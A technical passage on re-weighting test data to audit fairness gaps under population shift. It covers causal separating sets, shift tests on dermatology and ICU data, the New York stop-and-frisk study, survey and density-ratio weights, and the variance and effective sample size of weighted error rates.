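In the target, the feature X is therefore higher by γ for group 1 and unchanged for group 0. If a linear model predicts β₁X + β₂A plus a constant, its average prediction differs between the groups by β₁ + β₂ in the source and by β₁(1 + γ) + β₂ in the target. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = −1, the source gap is 0 and the target gap is γ, which could be any number because the source data don't restrict it.

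An auditor who has features from the target population can measure the gap in average predictions directly, because that gap needs no labels. Weighting could also recover the error rates in this example, since Y responds to the changed X and P(Y | X, A) stays the same. But the paper calls the change in X a measurement error, and a real measurement error would normally change the recorded X without changing the person. P(Y | X, A) would then change for group 1 only. Features from the target would show the shift in the distribution of X but not the change in P(Y | X, A).

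A causal graph can record such beliefs before choosing V. Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and an extra variable, C, stands for the population or site. An arrow from C to a variable means something about the site changes that variable directly.

The paper's main example is flu diagnosis. Exposure to the virus and age group (child or adult) both affect the chance of flu. Flu raises body temperature by an amount that depends on age. The sites have different proportions of children, and some have clinicians measure temperature while others rely on patients' reports. C therefore has arrows to age and temperature, but none to flu.

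A separating set is a set of features that, once known, make the label independent of C. Age and exposure form a separating set here, so people of the same age and exposure have the same chance of flu at every site. Adding temperature breaks this independence. A 38°C reading taken by a clinician is different evidence of flu from one reported by the patient, so people with the same age, exposure and recorded temperature have different chances of flu at different sites.

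An auditor whose model uses only age and exposure should therefore weight by those two variables and not by temperature. Temperature helps predict flu, but adding a variable can invalidate a correction that was valid without it.

If the model itself uses temperature, the correction fails whether or not the weights include it. The predictions are unstable if the weights leave temperature out, because they change with the method of measurement, and the labels are unstable if the weights include it. A separating set is enough to stabilise the labels, but an audit also needs stable predictions.

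The paper gives a similar example from intensive care, where the problem variable is blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test that some hospitals order less often than others. It advises drawing the graph conservatively, leaving out an arrow only when domain knowledge supports the omission. If no set of features passes, the algorithm returns no solution, and the auditor should then not publish a weighted figure as an estimate for the target.

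### Testing which distributions have shifted

With some labelled cases from the target, an auditor can test parts of the graph. For each variable, Schrouff and colleagues test whether its distribution, given its direct causes, differs between source and target. Suppose they want to know whether a skin condition is more common in Colombia among people of the same age and sex. Because one population may be older, they weight both datasets so that every combination of age and sex counts equally, then compare the weighted prevalences with a t-test. The weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish the two populations. They fit the classifier on one part of the data, run the test on another, and repeat this on many random resamples.

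Schrouff and colleagues checked the method on cases where they knew the answer. When they compared the American skin data with itself, the tests gave false alarms 2% to 8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When they discarded cases so that acne patients became about ten years older on average, the tests flagged age and acne but not the images, which they had not changed.

They then applied it to a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, trained on 12,024 American cases. They measured accuracy as how often the correct condition was among the model's top three predictions. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on American test cases, but by 12.86 points on 1,843 Colombian cases. It was lower on the Colombian cases than on the American ones, falling from 88.5% to 81.9% for adults under 30 and from 87.8% to 69.0% for those aged 65 and over.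 The tests showed that the Colombian patients were older, that three of 27 conditions differed in prevalence among patients of the same age and sex, and that the images differed even among patients with the same condition, age and sex.

The change in the images is evidence against label shift within groups, so an auditor could not simply reuse the American error rates. It is less clear whether feature weights would work, because that depends on P(Y | X, A), which these tests did not examine directly. Schrouff and colleagues infer that it changed as well, based on an arrow in their graph from the condition to the photograph. The inference depends on the direction of that arrow because pure covariate shift would normally also have changed both the prevalences and the images given each condition. The direction is reasonable, since diseases cause their symptoms, but it comes from medical knowledge,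 not from the test results.

Their other case used hospital records, with 17,641 patients in general intensive care units as the source and 10,442 patients in two cardiac units of the same hospital as the target. They trained a model on 80% of the source patients to predict which patients would stay longer than three days. The accuracy gap between the sexes grew from 1 percentage point in the general units to 2.7 in the cardiac units. Patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the general units and at an advantage in the cardiac units. Age, sex, existing illnesses and treatments all differed between the two groups of units. Given those variables, however, the tests found no significant difference in laboratory results and vital signs, or in the share of long stays.

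Schrouff and colleagues warn against using their tests to justify weighting by demographics, illnesses and treatments, because the tests can expose a problem but can't prove that a distribution is stable. A non-significant result may only mean that there were too few cases, or that a few very large weights made the comparison noisy. The hospital data also lacked the reason for admission, which differs between general and cardiac units and probably affects the length of stay.

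The tests can also miss changes that badly distort a fairness gap. They compare averages over all combinations of the causes, so a rise in one group can cancel an equal fall in another. An auditor should therefore run the tests separately within each group.

An auditor with as many labelled target cases as the Colombian dataset contains could measure the gap directly, as Schrouff and colleagues did, and would not need weights. The tests are more useful when the auditor has only a pilot sample that is too small to give reliable error rates for every group but large enough to reveal a big change in the labels. Schrouff and colleagues recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used, partly for this purpose.

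### The stop-and-frisk study

Kallus and Zhou's study of New York police stops shows how hard the conditions can be to meet. To calculate weights by precinct and race, they took resident figures from the 2010 American Community Survey, a census survey, and matched its small areas to precincts. They capped the weights at 10 and used Laplace smoothing, which adds a small constant to each count so that no share is zero.

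The table compares two versions of the model, one that satisfied equal opportunity in the stop data and one that satisfied equalized odds. It shows the estimated share of innocent people whom each version would target.

| Group | Equal opportunity, stop data | Equal opportunity, weighted | Equalized odds, stop data | Equalized odds, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
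| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |

Within a racial group, the weights vary only by precinct, so every change in the table comes from counting some precincts more and others less.

Including race in the weights was clearly right. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained the police database of stops through a lawsuit and analysed a year of it in *Stop-and-Frisk 2011* (2012). In the 17th Precinct, on Manhattan's East Side, Black and Latino people were 7.8% of residents but 71.4% of those stopped. In the 123rd, on Staten Island, the figures were 9.4% and 14.8%. The stop data therefore over-represent Black and Latino people by a factor of about 9 in the first precinct and about 1.6 in the second. Weights based on precinct alone would not account for that difference.

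Overlap is probably adequate for most combinations of precinct and race, since the police made 685,724 stops in 2011 alone. But smoothing cannot guarantee overlap, because if the police stopped nobody of a given race in some precinct, smoothing avoids a division by zero but adds no cases to represent residents of that race.

The labels are more doubtful. Officers act on things they see but do not record, so the people they stop may be more likely to carry a weapon than residents with the same recorded features. Officers also search some groups more than others. According to NYCLU, they frisked 57.5% of the Black and Latino people they stopped and 44.2% of the white people, and they will seldom find a hidden weapon without a frisk. These problems probably have little effect on the table, because frisks turned up a weapon only 1.9% of the time. Even if officers missed as many carriers as they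 found, nearly everyone counted as innocent would be innocent. The errors could matter much more for the study's estimate of the share of weapon carriers whom the model misses.

Because nearly everyone is innocent, the weighted figures depend mostly on how the model would score ordinary residents. They therefore rely on the study's assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, the model's other inputs have the same distribution among residents as among people stopped. Those inputs include sex, the type of location and 30 indicators of the officer's reasons for suspicion.

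The age and sex of the people stopped are strong evidence against this assumption. NYCLU found that Black and Latino males aged 14 to 24 were 4.7% of the city's population but 41.6% of the people stopped. Black and Latino people of all ages made up 86.6% of stops, so these young males accounted for about 48% of the stops within those groups. They were only about 9% of Black and Latino residents, based on the population figures in NYCLU's *A Closer Look at Stop-and-Frisk in NYC*. Differences between precincts cannot explain this gap, because if the people stopped matched residents within every precinct and race, males aged 14 to 24 would have to be nearly half of the Black or Latino residents in some precinct.

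Kallus and Zhou do not list age as an input, but it would still matter if officers record different reasons for stopping teenagers and pensioners. Sex is an input, and its distribution also differs between the people stopped and residents. If males made up only about half of the Black and Latino people stopped, the same share as among residents, the police would have stopped almost no Black or Latino men over 24. But NYCLU reports that people aged 25 to 34 accounted for a quarter of all stops between 2003 and 2024.

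The assumption about reasons for suspicion is even harder to defend. Officers cited "furtive movements" in 51.3% of stops in 2011 and "casing a victim or location" in 32.5%. They had to give reasons for every stop, so if residents had the same distribution of reasons as the people stopped, officers would have grounds to suspect almost everyone in the city. Kallus and Zhou justify the assumption by saying that the remaining inputs are not proxies for discrimination, but they acknowledge in their supplement that some may be. They also note there that the judge in *Floyd v. City of New York*, a lawsuit over the programme, raised this possibility about the recorded reasons.

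Residents may also be the wrong target population, because a policy for stopping pedestrians applies to whoever is on the street. In Midtown South, around Times Square, the number of stops in 2011 equalled 51.6% of the resident population, and NYCLU left the precinct out of its ranking of stops per resident because so many of the people there live elsewhere. Residents are still a common benchmark, and the NYPD used census figures by race and precinct in its own reporting on stops.

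The weighted figures are more credible as a narrower estimate of how often the model would wrongly target innocent people if officers kept stopping the same sorts of people in each precinct, but distributed each racial group's stops across the city according to where that group lives. Read this way, they are good evidence that the equal rates in the stop data depended on where the stops took place, but weak evidence about the size of the gap among New Yorkers in general. Census data on age and sex by precinct and race could improve the weights, but no survey of residents could include an officer's reasons for suspecting them.

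## Where do the weights come from, and how much does the method matter?

Weights are most reliable when someone set each person's chance of entering the test set in advance, as survey designers do. An auditor who doesn't know those chances can compute weights from published census tables, as Kallus and Zhou did for New York, or estimate them by comparing the test set with a sample from the target population. Estimation can handle many more features, but different estimation methods may produce different weights from the same data.

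### Weights from a survey's design

Large government surveys deliberately sample some kinds of people more heavily than others. The designers know each person's chance of selection, so someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance gets a weight of 1,000. Agencies usually adjust these weights to allow for people who refuse to answer and to match census totals, so the published weights also depend on assumptions about who refuses.

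Wadekar and Reiter (2024) tested how much the weights matter when the true values are known, in *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data*. They treated 116,761 respondents to the US National Survey on Drug Use and Health as a complete population and drew samples of 10,000 from it. Each sample included about 6% of the people under 50 but 25% of the oldest group. They trained three models on 80% of each sample to predict illicit drug use in the past year, and used the other 20% to estimate sensitivity (the TPR) and specificity (one minus the FPR). They trained the balanced forest on data in which drug users and non-users were equally common. The table shows averages over 500 repetitions.

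| Model and metric | Population | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, sensitivity | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.478 |
| Logistic regression, specificity | 0.914 | 0.940 | 0.914 |
| Random forest, sensitivity | 0.460 | 0.399 | 0.444 |
| Random forest, specificity | 0.925 | 0.944 | 0.922 |
| Balanced random forest, sensitivity | 0.670 | 0.602 | 0.650 |
| Balanced random forest, specificity | 0.800 | 0.842 | 0.791 |

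Without weights, sensitivity came out 5 to 7 points too low and specificity 2 to 4 points too high. This is probably because older people use fewer drugs, so the models gave them low scores and missed more of the drug users among them. Weighting removed almost all of the error for logistic regression and about 70% of the sensitivity error for the random forests. The remaining error may come from the population figures rather than the weights, because those figures include the 8,000 people each model was trained on, and random forests usually classify their own training cases much better than new ones.

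Wadekar and Reiter then analysed two surveys without true population values to compare against. In the 2017 edition of the drug survey, weighting lowered a model's sensitivity from 0.71 to 0.63 and raised its specificity from 0.76 to 0.81. In the National Comorbidity Survey Replication, where the model predicted suicide attempts, weighting changed both figures by only 0.01. Relative to their average, the weights varied about twice as much in the first survey as in the second. Weighting also moved the drug survey's sensitivity in the opposite direction from the simulation, so an auditor cannot assume that unweighted figures are always wrong in the same direction.

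*Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a nine-step guideline for models built on health surveys. It treats weighted metrics as essential for prediction tasks and recommends variance estimates that reflect how the survey drew its sample. Many surveys sample whole clusters, such as counties, and people in the same cluster tend to be alike, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated people. In a national health survey of 6,064 adults, the standard error of average age was 0.22 years under the formula for a simple random sample and 0.54 years once the calculation allowed for weights and clusters. Supplying weights to a standard machine-learning library does not fix the understated standard error, because the library's functions ignore the clusters.

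Oh and colleagues also warn that a model may look equitable on such a survey while underperforming for the majority, because the survey over-samples minorities. Over-sampling could distort overall accuracy, but only uneven sampling within a group biases that group's own error rates. People aged 60 to 79 made up 40% of the survey's adults but 27% of the population, and an imbalance like that can change one group's error rates more than another's.

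Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, measured how weighting changes a gap between subgroups. Their model predicted how 4,591 American panel members had answered a question about AI's impact, giving each person a set of answers that should contain the real one 90% of the time. They compared how often the sets contained the real answer in 12 groups defined by race and education. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged 11.5 points without weights and 13.5 with them, and Rafe and Das conclude that unweighted evaluation understates disparities. The evidence for this is weak, because when they averaged each group's weighted result over 100 random splits of the data, the groups differed by only 5.6 points. More than half of the 13.5 therefore came from chance variation between splits. Weighting adds to that variation, which widens the gap between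 the best and worst of 12 small groups even if the real differences between them haven't changed.

Survey weights also make the test data representative only of the population the survey was designed to cover. To audit a model for one hospital's patients, an auditor would have to multiply each survey weight by a second weight that reflects how those patients differ from the country as a whole.

### Cell weights from census tables

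When the weighting variables have only a few categories, the auditor can sort people into cells and weight each cell by its share of the target population divided by its share of the test set. Survey statisticians call this poststratification, and it produced the urban and rural weights of 0.375 and 3.5 for group b. Target shares from a recent census table are fairly reliable, but the test set's shares may be poor estimates for cells with few cases.

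Everyone in a cell gets the same weight, even if the cell contains different kinds of people. Gopalan, Reingold and colleagues (2021) state in *Multicalibrated Partitions for Importance Weights* that this is acceptable if, within each cell, the weight is about right on average for every subgroup of interest. Weighting by location alone did not meet this condition in the earlier example, so the census table has to break down the weighting variables by protected group.

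If the population data gives only separate totals, such as age by group and district by group, the auditor can use raking, which scales the weights to match the first set of totals, then the second, and repeats until both match. Raking gets each total right but takes the relation between the variables from the test set. The weighted data could therefore have the right number of older people overall and the right number of people in each district, but too few older people in one district.

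### Weights estimated from two samples

With dozens of features, or continuous ones such as income, most cells would be empty. The auditor then needs the features, but not the labels, of a sample of people from the target population, and has to estimate the density ratio from that sample and the test data. Most methods estimate the ratio directly because, as *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) points out, estimating each density separately and dividing one by the other magnifies the errors. For example, if the source density at some point is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.005, the weight doubles.

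The simplest direct method uses a classifier, and *Nearest Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) notes that any standard classifier that produces probabilities will do. Within one group, the steps are:

1. Combine the test set with the target sample, keeping only the weighting variables and a marker of which sample each person came from.
2. Train the classifier to predict the probability that a person came from the target sample.
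3. Turn that probability into odds by dividing it by one minus itself.
4. Multiply the odds by the size of the test set divided by the size of the target sample.

The last step is necessary because the odds reflect the sizes of the samples as well as the densities. By Bayes' rule,

P(target | x) / P(test set | x) = (n_target / n_test) × q(x) / p(x)

Suppose group b's test set has 160 urban and 40 rural people, and the target sample has 300 urban and 700 rural. A well-fitted classifier gives an urban person a probability of 300/460 = 0.65 of coming from the target, so the odds are 300/160 = 1.875. Multiplying by 200/1,000, the ratio of the sample sizes, gives the familiar weight of 0.375. For a rural person the odds are 700/40 = 17.5 and the weight is 3.5. If the auditor forgot to multiply by this ratio, every weight would be five times too large. The error would cancel from the TPR, but it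 would distort the version of the PPV that divides by the target's selection rate.

The other methods differ mainly in what they minimise.

| Method | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| Classifier, such as logistic regression | Error in the predicted probability that a person belongs to the target sample |
| Kernel mean matching | Distance between the weighted test set and the target sample, averaged over many functions of the features |
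| KLIEP | Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target distribution to the weighted source distribution |
| LSIF and uLSIF | Squared error of the estimated ratio, averaged over the source |
| Balancing weights | Differences in chosen feature means, plus a penalty for uneven weights |

A kernel measures how similar two people's features are. Matching averages of the kernel amounts to matching the means of a very large collection of functions, so kernel mean matching can correct differences in a distribution's shape as well as its average. It does this without modelling either density, as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) describes.

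KLIEP, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, represents the ratio as a function r(x). *Direct Learning of Sparse Changes in Markov Networks by Density Ratio* (2013) gives its objective, which is to maximize the average of log r(x) over the target sample. The function must never be negative and must average 1 over the source. Without the second requirement, the procedure could keep increasing r everywhere.

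Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) comes from Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*. It looks for the function r closest to the true ratio w, although nobody knows w. This is possible because expanding the squared error leaves only one term that contains both functions, the source average of r × w, and the weighting identity makes that equal to the target average of r. The auditor can therefore minimise

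½ × (average of r² over the test set) − (average of r over the target sample)

For group b this is 0.4u² + 0.1v² − 0.3u − 0.7v, where u is the urban weight and v the rural one, and its minimum is at u = 0.375 and v = 3.5. The variant uLSIF drops the requirement that the weights be positive, so it can find them by solving a set of linear equations. It then sets any negative weights to zero, as *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift* (2017) explains. Kanamori and colleagues also derive a formula for its cross-validation score, so comparing settings by how well they fit held-out data takes little computation.

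Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori show that existing density-ratio methods are special cases of a single framework. With two locations and no penalties, all the methods in the table give the same weights. They diverge when there are many features, because every method involves guessing the ratio where data are thin. Gopalan and colleagues show that, without assumptions about the two populations, no efficient algorithm can recover the right weight for every individual. Their proof compares truly random data with the output of a cryptographic random-number generator. No feasible test can tell the two apart, although the correct weights are completely different. Real populations are less extreme, but a good fit still requires the ratio to have roughly the shape the method assumes.

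### Why weights can fit the population and fail a small group

Most of these methods minimise an average over everybody, so a group that makes up 5% of the data has little influence on the result. Suppose group b is 5% of both the test set and the target, and the auditor fits one set of weights to everyone by location. The test set is 80% urban and the target 77.5%, so the weights are 0.97 for urban people and 1.125 for rural people. The weighted test set then matches the target's overall mix, but group b is 77.5% urban when it should be 30%, and its weighted TPR is 0.83 instead of 0.69. When the groups were equal in size, pooled weights gave 0.765, so the smaller group b is, the less they correct its error rate.

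To solve the problem, the classifier needs an interaction between group and location, which lets the effect of location differ between groups, or the auditor can fit a separate classifier for each group. Adding group membership as just one more feature does not solve it, because in an ordinary logistic regression this multiplies all the weights in group b by the same constant, which cancels out of the group's error rates.

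Researchers who estimate treatment effects have studied this problem in more detail. They often re-weight untreated people to resemble treated ones, which is the same calculation with untreated people as the source and treated people as the target. *Propensity Score Weighting for Causal Subgroup Analysis* (2020) reviewed 16 relevant publications and found that half analysed subgroups, but none reported whether the weights had balanced the features within those subgroups.

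In *Varying impacts of letters of recommendation on college admissions*, Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein (2020) re-weighted applicants to the University of California, Berkeley who had not submitted letters to resemble the 11,143 who had. They used 41 strata based on disadvantage, predicted chance of admission, the first reader's score and the college. Balancing weights that ignored the strata matched the overall feature means perfectly but left poor balance within subgroups. A logistic regression with separate coefficients for every stratum had very poor balance even overall, because it had too many coefficients to estimate. Partial pooling worked best. It required exact balance overall, penalised imbalance within each stratum, and drew small strata towards a common model more strongly than large ones. They also show that reducing the imbalance within a subgroup limits the error of its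 estimate.

An auditor with a few large groups can fit the weights separately for each group, but partial pooling is probably better for small groups. Neither approach guarantees balance. In *Propensity Score Weighting to Ensure Balance in Key Subgroups or Strata*, Mackay, Verma and colleagues (2026) fitted separate models to two strata in a simulated set of 180 patients, where treated patients were much younger than untreated ones. After weighting, the remaining difference in average age was 0.90 standard deviations overall, but 0.44 in one stratum and 1.47 in the other.

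### Checking the weights within each group

If the weights are ratios of feature densities within a group, they should average about 1 over that group's test cases. Group b's weights do, since its 200 cases have a total weight of 160 × 0.375 + 40 × 3.5 = 200. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains that only weights averaging 1 turn the source into a proper probability distribution. The auditor should check the average before any rescaling, because rescaling forces it to 1. An average far from 1 suggests a badly fitted model, but an average of 1 is weak evidence of a good fit, because giving everyone a weight of 1 would also produce it.

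A more demanding check compares the weighted mean of each feature with its mean in the target sample, separately for each group. The pooled weights above would fail this check. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* proves that matching the means of some features also matches the mean of any linear combination of them, but that result does not extend to other functions. For example, weights could reproduce a group's average age and still give it too few people over 75. The auditor should therefore also compare shares above important cut-offs, products of features and the model's own score. Balancing methods match their chosen means by construction, so the check is informative only for features they did not use.

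Mackay and colleagues recommend further checks within each stratum, including looking for extreme weights, plotting the predicted probabilities to find where the populations do not overlap, and calculating the effective sample size. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision.

### How far the methods can disagree

Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) compared these estimators in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, but they used density ratios to define fairness measures rather than to correct for a shift between populations. Their models predict numbers, such as a student's grade average, so there are no true or false positives to count. To compute one measure, called independence, they divide how common each prediction is in one group by how common it is in the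 other, then average the results. Two other measures also use the true outcome.

Almajed and colleagues trained 22 models on each of three datasets, covering law students (about 20,000 records), crime in American communities (2,000) and medical insurance costs (1,300). They then ranked the models by fairness, estimating the ratios with ordinary, ridge and lasso logistic regression, two kernel versions of logistic regression, LSIF, and uLSIF at four settings. They report rank correlations and do not count reversals, but Kendall's correlation, τ, can be converted into the share of pairs that are reversed. If no models tie, two methods disagree about which model is fairer in (1 − τ)/2 of all pairs. The table applies this formula to the independence measure.

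| Pairs of models ranked in the opposite order to logistic regression | Law school | Crime | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Kernel logistic, Gaussian | 14% | 47% | 70% |
| Kernel logistic, polynomial | 45% | 65% | 47% |
| LSIF | 27% | 39% | 48% |

Random rankings would disagree about half the time, so on the two smaller datasets the choice of method often decided which model looked fairer. The close agreement with lasso is not very reassuring, because lasso is logistic regression with a penalty that has little effect with only one or two inputs.

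Poor overlap between the groups explains part of the disagreement. Where the groups barely overlap, a classifier's probabilities can approach 1, and a rise from 0.9990 to 0.9999 increases the ratio from 999 to 9,999. When Almajed and colleagues capped the probabilities at 0.99, one model's independence score in the crime data fell from 79.8 to 8.2. With a cap of 0.9, it fell to 0.94. They also created 40 artificial datasets in which the groups moved steadily apart. The average correlation between estimated and true scores fell from 0.94 where the groups were closest to 0.66 where they were furthest apart. The correlation for ordinary logistic regression stayed at 0.96, but the test gave it an advantage, because the logarithm of the ratio between two normal distributions with equal spread is exactly linear, as logistic regression assumes.

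These reversal rates do not carry over to a weighted audit, because independence averages the ratios themselves and a few huge values can dominate it, whereas a weighted TPR always lies between 0 and 1. But the same estimators can still disagree badly when two samples barely overlap, even with one or two inputs, and an audit may need dozens. An auditor can test for this by computing the fairness gap with two quite different methods, such as logistic regression and balancing weights, after choosing which result will be the main one. If the two gaps differ widely, the data do not determine the weights well enough to rely on either.

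## How noisy are re-weighted fairness gaps, and why do small groups suffer most?

Weighting makes an estimate depend heavily on a few cases. In the urban–rural example, group b has 100 qualified test cases, and the 20 rural ones carry 70% of the weight. Rejecting one more of those rural people would lower the group's weighted true positive rate (TPR) by 3.5 points, while rejecting one more urban person would lower it by 0.4 points. Without weights, either would lower it by 1 point. The test set includes these particular rural people partly by chance, so the weighted gap of 0.15 needs a margin of error.

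### The variance of a weighted rate

Let θ be the group's true TPR in the target population. The error of the weighted estimate is

weighted TPR − θ = Σ wᵢ (Ŷᵢ − θ) / Σ wᵢ

where both sums run over the group's labelled positives. If the weights are right, the numerator averages zero across repeated test sets. Test cases are independent, so its variance is the sum of the variances of its terms, and each term's square estimates that term's variance. The denominator also varies from one test set to the next, but in a large sample it varies little relative to its size, so the usual approximation treats it as fixed. Replacing θ with its estimate gives

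variance ≈ Σ wᵢ² (Ŷᵢ − weighted TPR)² / (Σ wᵢ)²

Rebeschini's lecture notes give the same formula for any weighted average of this kind. The false positive rate and positive predictive value are also such averages, taken over the group's actual negatives and its predicted positives, respectively. Owen (2018) cautions in *Monte Carlo* that the formula gives the variance of an approximation to the estimator, so it is less reliable in small samples.

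In group b, an approved person deviates from 0.69 by 0.31 and a rejected person by −0.69. The 80 urban people contribute 1.5 to the numerator and the 20 rural people contribute 60.8. Dividing the total of 62.3 by 100² gives a variance of 0.0062 and a standard error of 0.079. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 20 rural people, because the formula squares the weights, and a rural weight is about 9 times an urban one, which makes its square about 87 times as large.

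### Effective sample size

A simpler formula needs only the weights. If the squared deviations are about the same size whatever the weight, they can be replaced by their average, θ(1 − θ), and the variance becomes θ(1 − θ) / n_eff, where

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

This quantity, the effective sample size n_eff, equals n when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single case has nearly all the weight. Dividing n by n_eff gives the design effect, the factor by which weighting multiplies the variance. *Power and Sample Size for Marginal Structural Models* (2020) traces the design effect to the survey statistician Leslie Kish, who introduced it in 1965, and notes that its main convenience is that it does not depend on the outcome being averaged. For a TPR that outcome is the model's decision, so an auditor can calculate the design effect before running the model, but still needs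 the labels to know whose weights to include.

For group b's qualified cases, the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 256.25, so n_eff is 100² / 256.25, or about 39. Weighting therefore reduces the group's effective sample size by 61%. Group a's weights are all 1, so its 1,000 qualified cases still count as 1,000.

### Intervals for the example

The variance of a gap is the sum of the two groups' variances if their samples are independent. The table shows 95% intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

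| Method | Estimated gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0 | 0.038 | −0.075 to 0.075 |
| Weighted, direct formula | 0.15 | 0.080 | −0.006 to 0.306 |
| Weighted, Kish's effective sample size | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.003 to 0.297 |

The unweighted interval is half as wide as the others but excludes the true gap of 0.15, because its width reflects sampling error and not bias.

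The gap is statistically significant under the weighted interval from Kish's rule, but narrowly not under the one from the direct formula. Kish's rule assumes that weights are unrelated to outcomes, which *balance* (2023), a paper on a Python package for survey weighting, calls "haphazard weights". Here they are related, because the model approves 60% of qualified rural people and 90% of qualified urban people. Decisions vary more when the approval rate is closer to 50%, so the average squared deviation is 0.25 for rural people and 0.13 for urban people. Kish's rule uses 0.21 for everyone, which is too low for the rural people, who contribute most of the variance. The group's 100 cases are worth about 34 by the direct formula, compared with 39 by Kish's rule. Kish's rule would instead overstate the variance if the model nearly always approved the heavily weighted people.

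An auditor should use the direct formula for the interval and keep Kish's figure for planning and diagnosis. The auditor should not read much into whether the interval narrowly excludes or includes zero, because with a standard error of 0.08, a true gap of 0.15 would be statistically significant in only about 47% of audits of this size.

The raw estimate can be put on the same scale. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) uses a "bias-adjusted" effective sample size, the size of the simple random sample whose average would have the same mean squared error, which includes both bias and variance. The raw TPR for group b is 0.15 too high, so its mean squared error is 0.15² + 0.0013 = 0.024, and a random sample of only 9 qualified people from the target would be as accurate. Even with a million test cases from the same source, the bias would keep the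 effective sample size below 10. Weighting therefore improves the estimate here, raising the effective sample size from 9 to 34, even though it widens the interval.

Nearly all the variance of the weighted gap comes from group b, so doubling group a's test cases would hardly narrow the interval. The auditor would need about 460 qualified members of group b from the same source to estimate the weighted gap to within 0.075, the precision that the raw interval appears to have.

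### How far apart the populations are

The loss of precision depends on how much the target differs from the source, and the connection is exact. With p for the source shares and q for the target shares, the average squared weight in the source is

Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)]² = Σ q(x) × [q(x) / p(x)]

The right-hand side is the average weight of people in the target. For group b it is 0.3 × 0.375 + 0.7 × 3.5 = 2.56, which equals the design effect of 100/39. When weights average 1, the expected effective sample size is roughly n divided by this average.

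This quantity equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) identifies it as the exponential of another such measure, the Rényi divergence of order 2, and uses it to derive an upper bound on a fixed model's true error rate. For group b's 200 test cases, the bound is 31 points above the weighted estimate, with 95% confidence. The approximate variance formula would give a margin of about 8 points. The bound does not assume that errors follow a normal distribution, but it is too loose to settle most audits.

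The distance between the two populations grows as differences in more features add up. Suppose the features are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with variance 1 in both populations but has a mean half a standard deviation higher in the target. A shift of that size is unremarkable in any one feature, but over d features the average squared weight is exp(d × 0.5²).

| Features that shift | Average squared weight | Share of the sample left |
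|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 78% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 29% |
| 10 | 12.2 | 8% |
| 20 | 148 | 0.7% |

After weighting on 10 such features, a group with 100 positives would give an estimate about as precise as one from 8 unweighted positives. With 20 features, the group would effectively have no data. The lecture notes *Monte Carlo methods* explain that in examples like this the error still falls in proportion to 1/√n, however many features there are, but the constant multiplying 1/√n grows exponentially with the number of features.

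Real features are usually correlated, which can reduce the loss of effective sample size. If every pair of the 10 features had a correlation of 0.5 and all shifted in the same direction, the effective sample size would be 63% of the actual one, because the ten shifts would largely reflect a single shift. The number of weighting variables is therefore a poor guide to the loss, and an auditor should calculate the effective sample size from the actual weights.

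Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, use a different distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence L of the target from the source, which is the average logarithm of the weight among people in the target. They show that in many settings the sample must be on the order of exp(L). The estimate is likely to be close if the sample is much larger than that, but badly wrong for some outcomes if it is much smaller. The result also covers estimates that divide by the sum of the weights.

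For the 20 normal features, exp(L) is 12, while the average squared weight is 148. Rare samples with enormous weights push up the variance, so a typical sample can do better than the variance suggests. Neither number is the sample size that an audit needs. Owen calculates that Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem would require more than 6.5 trillion times exp(L) cases to guarantee success with 95% confidence. Their result is more useful for ruling out sample sizes that are far too small than for choosing one.

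### When the variance is infinite

A difference in spread can add more noise than a difference in averages. Suppose a feature has mean 0 in both populations, with variance 1 in the source and variance v in the target. The average squared weight is 1/√(v(2 − v)) when v is below 2.

| Target variance | Average squared weight | Share of the sample left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 87% |
| 1.9 | 2.3 | 44% |
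| 1.99 | 7.1 | 14% |
| 2 or more | Infinite | None, by this formula |

People further from the mean get larger weights but are rarer. When v is 2 or more, the squared weights grow at least as fast as people become rarer, so the average squared weight is infinite. Cortes and colleagues give the same condition in terms of standard deviations. For the average to be finite, the source's standard deviation must be more than about 0.71 times the target's. When they trained classifiers on weighted data with a ratio of 0.3, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training cases. With a ratio of 0.75, just above the threshold, training succeeded fairly quickly.

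A weighted TPR always lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is finite. The approximation fails because this variance no longer shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The formula still returns a finite number for any given test set, so the auditor can't tell from the output that this number has no stable value to converge to. It will tend to jump whenever a larger sample includes a person with a more extreme weight.

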